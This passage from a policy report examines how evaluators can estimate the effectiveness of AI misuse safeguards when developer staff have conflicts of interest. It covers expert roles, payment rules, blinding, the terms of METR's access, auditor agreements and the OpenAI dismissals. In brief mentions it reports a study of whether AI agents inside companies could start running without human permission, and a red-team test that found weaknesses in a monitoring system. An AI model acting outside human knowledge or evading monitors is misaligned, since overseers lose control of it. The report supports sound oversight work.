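(The names can mislead. In the NRC's 2024 guidance, "proponent experts" are the people who make the estimates. An organiser who took the role names from one document and the rules from the other could hand the estimate to the very person the rules were supposed to keep away from it.)

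Suppose a developer pays for a study to estimate what share of misusers it catches within a month. The evaluators begin by listing the records they want, so that the company doesn't choose which facts they see. At the first workshop, on data, one of the company's safeguard engineers presents the records as a resource expert. She reports that the company banned 200 accounts last year and caught 30 of the 40 red teamers who secretly posed as misusers. She explains how the company recruited the red teamers, when the classifier was offline, and what is missing from the logs. The evaluators can ask her factual questions, such as whether any of the 40 used a stolen identity, but they don't ask her to estimate the detection rate.

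The second workshop deals with competing models. As a proponent, one of the engineer's colleagues argues for a detection rate of 80%, because the company has improved its classifier since the test. A fraud investigator argues for 40%, because criminals hide better than red teamers do. The evaluators question both of them and add a model of their own, which gives 60%. Then they weight the three models without the proponents. If they give a weight of 0.3 to the engineer's figure, 0.2 to the investigator's and 0.5 to their own, the average is

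0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 62%

The risk model keeps all three values with their weights, so the disagreement stays visible in the result. At the third workshop, the evaluators present preliminary results and the peer reviewers challenge them. The engineer can correct a mistake about the logs, but she can't change a weight. She also confirms in writing that the evaluators have recorded her information correctly. The NRC requires this step in its simpler studies when evaluators consult outside experts.

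This arrangement gives the panel nearly everything the engineer knows, but it works less well when a reported fact depends on a judgement. For example, if the engineer says "We caught 30 of 40", that rate depends on how hard the company told those 40 people to try to hide. An engineer can also answer every question truthfully and leave out a problem that nobody asked about. To guard against this, at least one evaluator needs direct access to the logs, and preferably enough technical knowledge to notice when something is missing.

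The sponsor also keeps some influence through appointments. In a SSHAC study, it names the project manager, who signs the contracts with all participants and helps appoint the technical leaders. The EPA task force found that practitioners had not agreed on whether a sponsor should take part in choosing the experts. For studies likely to cause controversy, the task force suggested inviting nominations from the public. An AI developer could pay for a study while a regulator chose the evaluators, which would remove the developer's most obvious way of getting a sympathetic panel.

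In a small field, organisers will be tempted to give one person several roles. The NRC's earthquake guidelines allow an evaluator to act as a proponent for part of a workshop and then become impartial again. They report that this has been useful because such people have revealed weaknesses in their own models and sometimes recommended against using them. The NRC was more doubtful in its later guidance, warning that complete switches between roles are psychologically difficult. The experiments with plaintiffs and defendants support these doubts. People who knew their side before reading the evidence kept seeing it from that side, even when a neutral guess would have paid better. A safeguard engineer should therefore not become an evaluator of her own company's safeguard, even if she seems fair as a witness.

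The full procedure is expensive. Its third level, one of the two most demanding, needs at least five evaluators, ideally five peer reviewers, and three workshops. The NRC has also run smaller versions on other subjects. In a study of valve leaks at a nuclear plant, six specialists supplied both the data and the estimates, and video interviews replaced the first workshop. A study of that size would suit an AI safeguard better, because the developer may change the safeguard before a full study finishes. But when the same people supply the data and make the estimates, those roles are no longer separate.

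Nobody knows whether the procedure makes estimates more accurate. The NRC recommends the higher levels because they give regulators more confidence and produce results that are less likely to need revision. Both are valuable, but a stable estimate can be wrong. The studies concern ground shaking that might occur once in 10,000 years, so their estimates are even harder to check than most estimates about AI.

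### Pay and shareholdings

A developer can also give people a financial reason to find the truth. The imaginary developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues pays its contracted red teamers the flat wage and bonus described earlier, and bars them from owning its shares or gaining substantially from the model's release. Members of the public can enter a bounty competition that pays only for harmful requests they get the system to answer. The developer doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through routine repairs of weaknesses, because the safeguards might otherwise become good at stopping only this team.

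Paying only for success can discourage people from attacking a strong safeguard. Suppose the bounty is $10,000 and a skilled person has a 1% chance per hour of earning it. The expected pay is $100 an hour, so many people will try. If the developer makes the safeguard ten times harder to beat, the expected pay falls to $10 an hour, and most of them will do something else. The developer then sees no successful attacks, but can't tell how much of this is due to the safeguard and how much to the lack of attackers. The contractors' flat wage solves this problem because they are paid to keep looking even when they find nothing. A developer that offers bounties should publish the hours people spent as well as the number of successes.

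These payments reward people for breaking a safeguard, which anyone can observe. Rewarding an honest *estimate* is harder when the expert has a stake. Suppose a safeguard engineer has to give the probability that the next red team will succeed within 40 hours. The organisers pay her

K × (1 − error²)

where the error is the difference between her probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. With this rule and no other interests, she does best on average by giving her true belief. If she lowers her answer by an amount *d*, her expected payment falls by *Kd*².

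Now suppose that she also gains *Bd* from the lower answer, because it makes a delayed release less likely. Her total gain from shading the answer is *Bd* − *Kd*², which is greatest at

d = B/(2K)

Barring shareholders is far cheaper than paying them enough to offset their financial stake. The shareholder in the earlier example had $100,000 at stake in a delay. If each percentage point she takes off her answer makes the delay one percentage point less likely, *B* is $100,000. To limit the shading to one percentage point, *K* would have to be 100,000/(2 × 0.01), or $5 million, for one question. With a more realistic *K* of $10,000, the best *d* would be 5, or 500 percentage points, so she would gain most by answering zero.

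The calculation covers only deliberate shading of estimates. As the role-play by Moore and colleagues suggested, a payment rule can't correct an opinion that the expert thinks is accurate.

Testing experts on questions with known answers has a similar weakness. Soares and colleagues note that Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on such questions, may increase the influence of people who are informed but biased. An engineer might predict red-team hours almost perfectly, receive most of the weight, and then bias her estimate of how quickly novices give up in her company's favour. The test would reveal this bias only if it included questions where the evidence was vague and her company would prefer a particular answer.

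### Estimates with and without the developer's people

Organisers can also let developer-affiliated experts give estimates, but collect and publish them separately. Suppose a regulator's threshold is seven expected deaths a year, and 100 would be expected without a safeguard. Ten experts privately estimate what share of attempts will get past the safeguard. The four who work for the developer answer 3%, 4%, 4% and 5%. The six independent experts answer 5%, 6%, 8%, 8%, 9% and 12%.

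| Whose estimates count | Average share getting past | Expected deaths per year | Below the threshold of seven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developer-affiliated experts | 4% | 4 | Yes |
| Six independent experts | 8% | 8 | No |
| All ten | 6.4% | 6.4 | Yes |

If a report gave only the combined figure of 6.4, the regulator would not see that the developer's own staff had changed the decision. With all three rows, the regulator knows it has to look into the difference.

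The employees may know more than the independent experts, so the gap doesn't prove that they are biased. It is a factor of two, not much more than the gap between the two groups in SaferAI's pilot study. To find out, the organisers can ask the employees for their reasons and pass the evidence on to the independent experts before a second round. For example, the company may have added another classifier last month and be able to show the test results. If the independent experts then lower their average to 6.5%, the new evidence has explained 1.5 of the four percentage points between the groups. The remaining 2.5 could be due to bias, to experience that the employees can't put into words, or to the independent experts' reluctance to change their minds.

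In this example, the safeguard now passes on the independent estimates alone. This suggests a rule organisers could announce at the start: publish everyone's estimates, but base the decision on the independent experts' second round. Developers would then have a reason to share evidence, because their employees' estimates wouldn't count without it. But they would also have a reason to leave out unfavourable evidence, so the independent experts should again choose which records to request.

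The method needs enough people in each group for the averages to be meaningful, and the first answers have to be private so that neither group influences the other. Each answer also has to be recorded with its group. The EPA task force notes that reports commonly name the experts and their institutions but don't have to link each judgement to a person. Labelling answers only as "affiliated" or "independent" would usually show the group without identifying the person, though not if there is just one engineer on the panel.

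### Hiding the sponsor and the threshold

The side paying the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment could not have influenced them if they hadn't known which side it was. Removing a client's name from an offender's file is easy, but disguising an AI safeguard is much harder. Only a few companies run the most capable models, and their systems differ in what they refuse and how they word refusals. A red teamer who has tested several of them could probably identify one within minutes, and an engineer would recognise her own company's logs at once.

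Blinding is more practical for experts who don't work with the product. A terrorism analyst can estimate the number of attempts, and an epidemiologist the deaths per attack, without knowing which developer will use the answer. Threat specialists could read two companies' red-team results labelled A and B. If the developer's identity can't stay hidden, revealing it later may still help. In the lawsuit experiments, people who learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence were much less biased. An organiser could therefore have outside experts study the evidence and write down a first estimate before telling them who is paying.

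Hiding how close the result is to a threshold can be just as useful. The NRC notes that a power company may already have picked a reactor design qualified for a certain level of earthquake shaking, and people building the hazard model may be tempted to keep the answer below that level. It therefore suggests showing evaluators their early results only in relation to a base case, without the actual strength of the shaking.

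For an AI safeguard, suppose the first version of the model gives eight deaths a year and the threshold is seven. The evaluators would see the eight as 1.00. If halving the repair time reduced deaths to 5.6, they would see 0.70, and if doubling red teamers' pay raised deaths to 8.2, they would see 1.03. They could tell that repair time deserves more attention, but not that a slightly more generous assumption about it would bring the estimate below the threshold. Anyone who knew the developer's internal risk estimate could guess the actual figures, which is another reason not to use its employees as evaluators.

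### What an outside reviewer depends on

All these methods assume that somebody outside the company can see enough to judge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses an unusual amount about the terms of such access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored them. The report examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, rather than misuse by customers, but a reviewer of misuse safeguards would need much the same access.

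| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Whether a company stayed in the project | The company, which could leave without any announcement until it had approved information for publication |
| Which unpublished facts appeared | The company |
| Whether readers learned of a deletion | METR, which mentioned deletions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| The conclusions and wording of the public report | METR, after giving the companies a week's notice and considering their comments |

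The last row was an improvement, because some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for a company's approval. The most serious weakness is that a company can leave silently, which can distort the whole set of published results. Suppose eight companies enter a project like this, and the reviewer finds four of them reassuring and four worrying. If two of the worrying ones withdraw, readers see four reassuring results out of six and never learn that the true share was half. METR lists four participants, and by design nobody can tell from the list whether any other company began.

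METR also explains how its need for good relations affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and objected to relatively few deletions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and says that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose. These choices don't mean that the conclusions were wrong, but a regulator choosing between two companies' safeguards would want the comparisons that METR tried to avoid.

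Refusing payment doesn't remove this dependence, because METR also uses the access companies give it for its own research and engineering. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download. An evaluator can study a downloaded model without permission, but needs the company's cooperation to see a hosted system's ban records and monitoring logs, which exist only inside the company.

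Access can even depend on a single employee. METR's red-team test of Anthropic's monitoring system, which found the weaknesses described earlier, began because an Anthropic employee proposed it.

### Evaluators and auditors under the new agreements

Companies can't withdraw so easily if they have promised outside review in advance. Those that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. After release, signatories are supposed to give outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards.

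These evaluators test the model, but the company still estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. It must use "state of the art" methods for the estimate, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the term. A company could therefore satisfy the requirement for independent testing and still let its own staff supply every expert judgement in the risk model. The exception for failed searches is understandable because few people are qualified, but it would be safer if someone other than the company decided whether the search had been good enough.

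American companies have made a newer and less detailed promise. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

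The companies also hire the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before 2008. This arrangement can work when an auditor checks whether a company followed its procedures, if the standards are specific. It is riskier when the auditor judges how much a safeguard reduces risk, because a wide range of answers could pass as honest.

### Whether employees can speak freely

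A resource expert is useful only if she can answer candidly, including about failures. A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain that can be. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), reported that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

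The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. Companies need rules about sensitive information, and details of a safeguard's weaknesses could help attackers. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, an engineer who reads about the case before joining a panel may say as little as possible because she can't tell what she is allowed to disclose. Her silence would be hard to notice, since a panel that hears of no failures may conclude that there were none.

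Organisers can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with the developer beforehand which records its employees may discuss and with whom. The agreement should let evaluators question engineers without their managers present, and should bar the developer from punishing employees for truthful answers within its terms. The NRC expects its experts to be willing to be publicly named alongside their judgements. This is reasonable for independent evaluators, but an engineer may speak more openly about her employer's failures if the published report gives the facts without her name.
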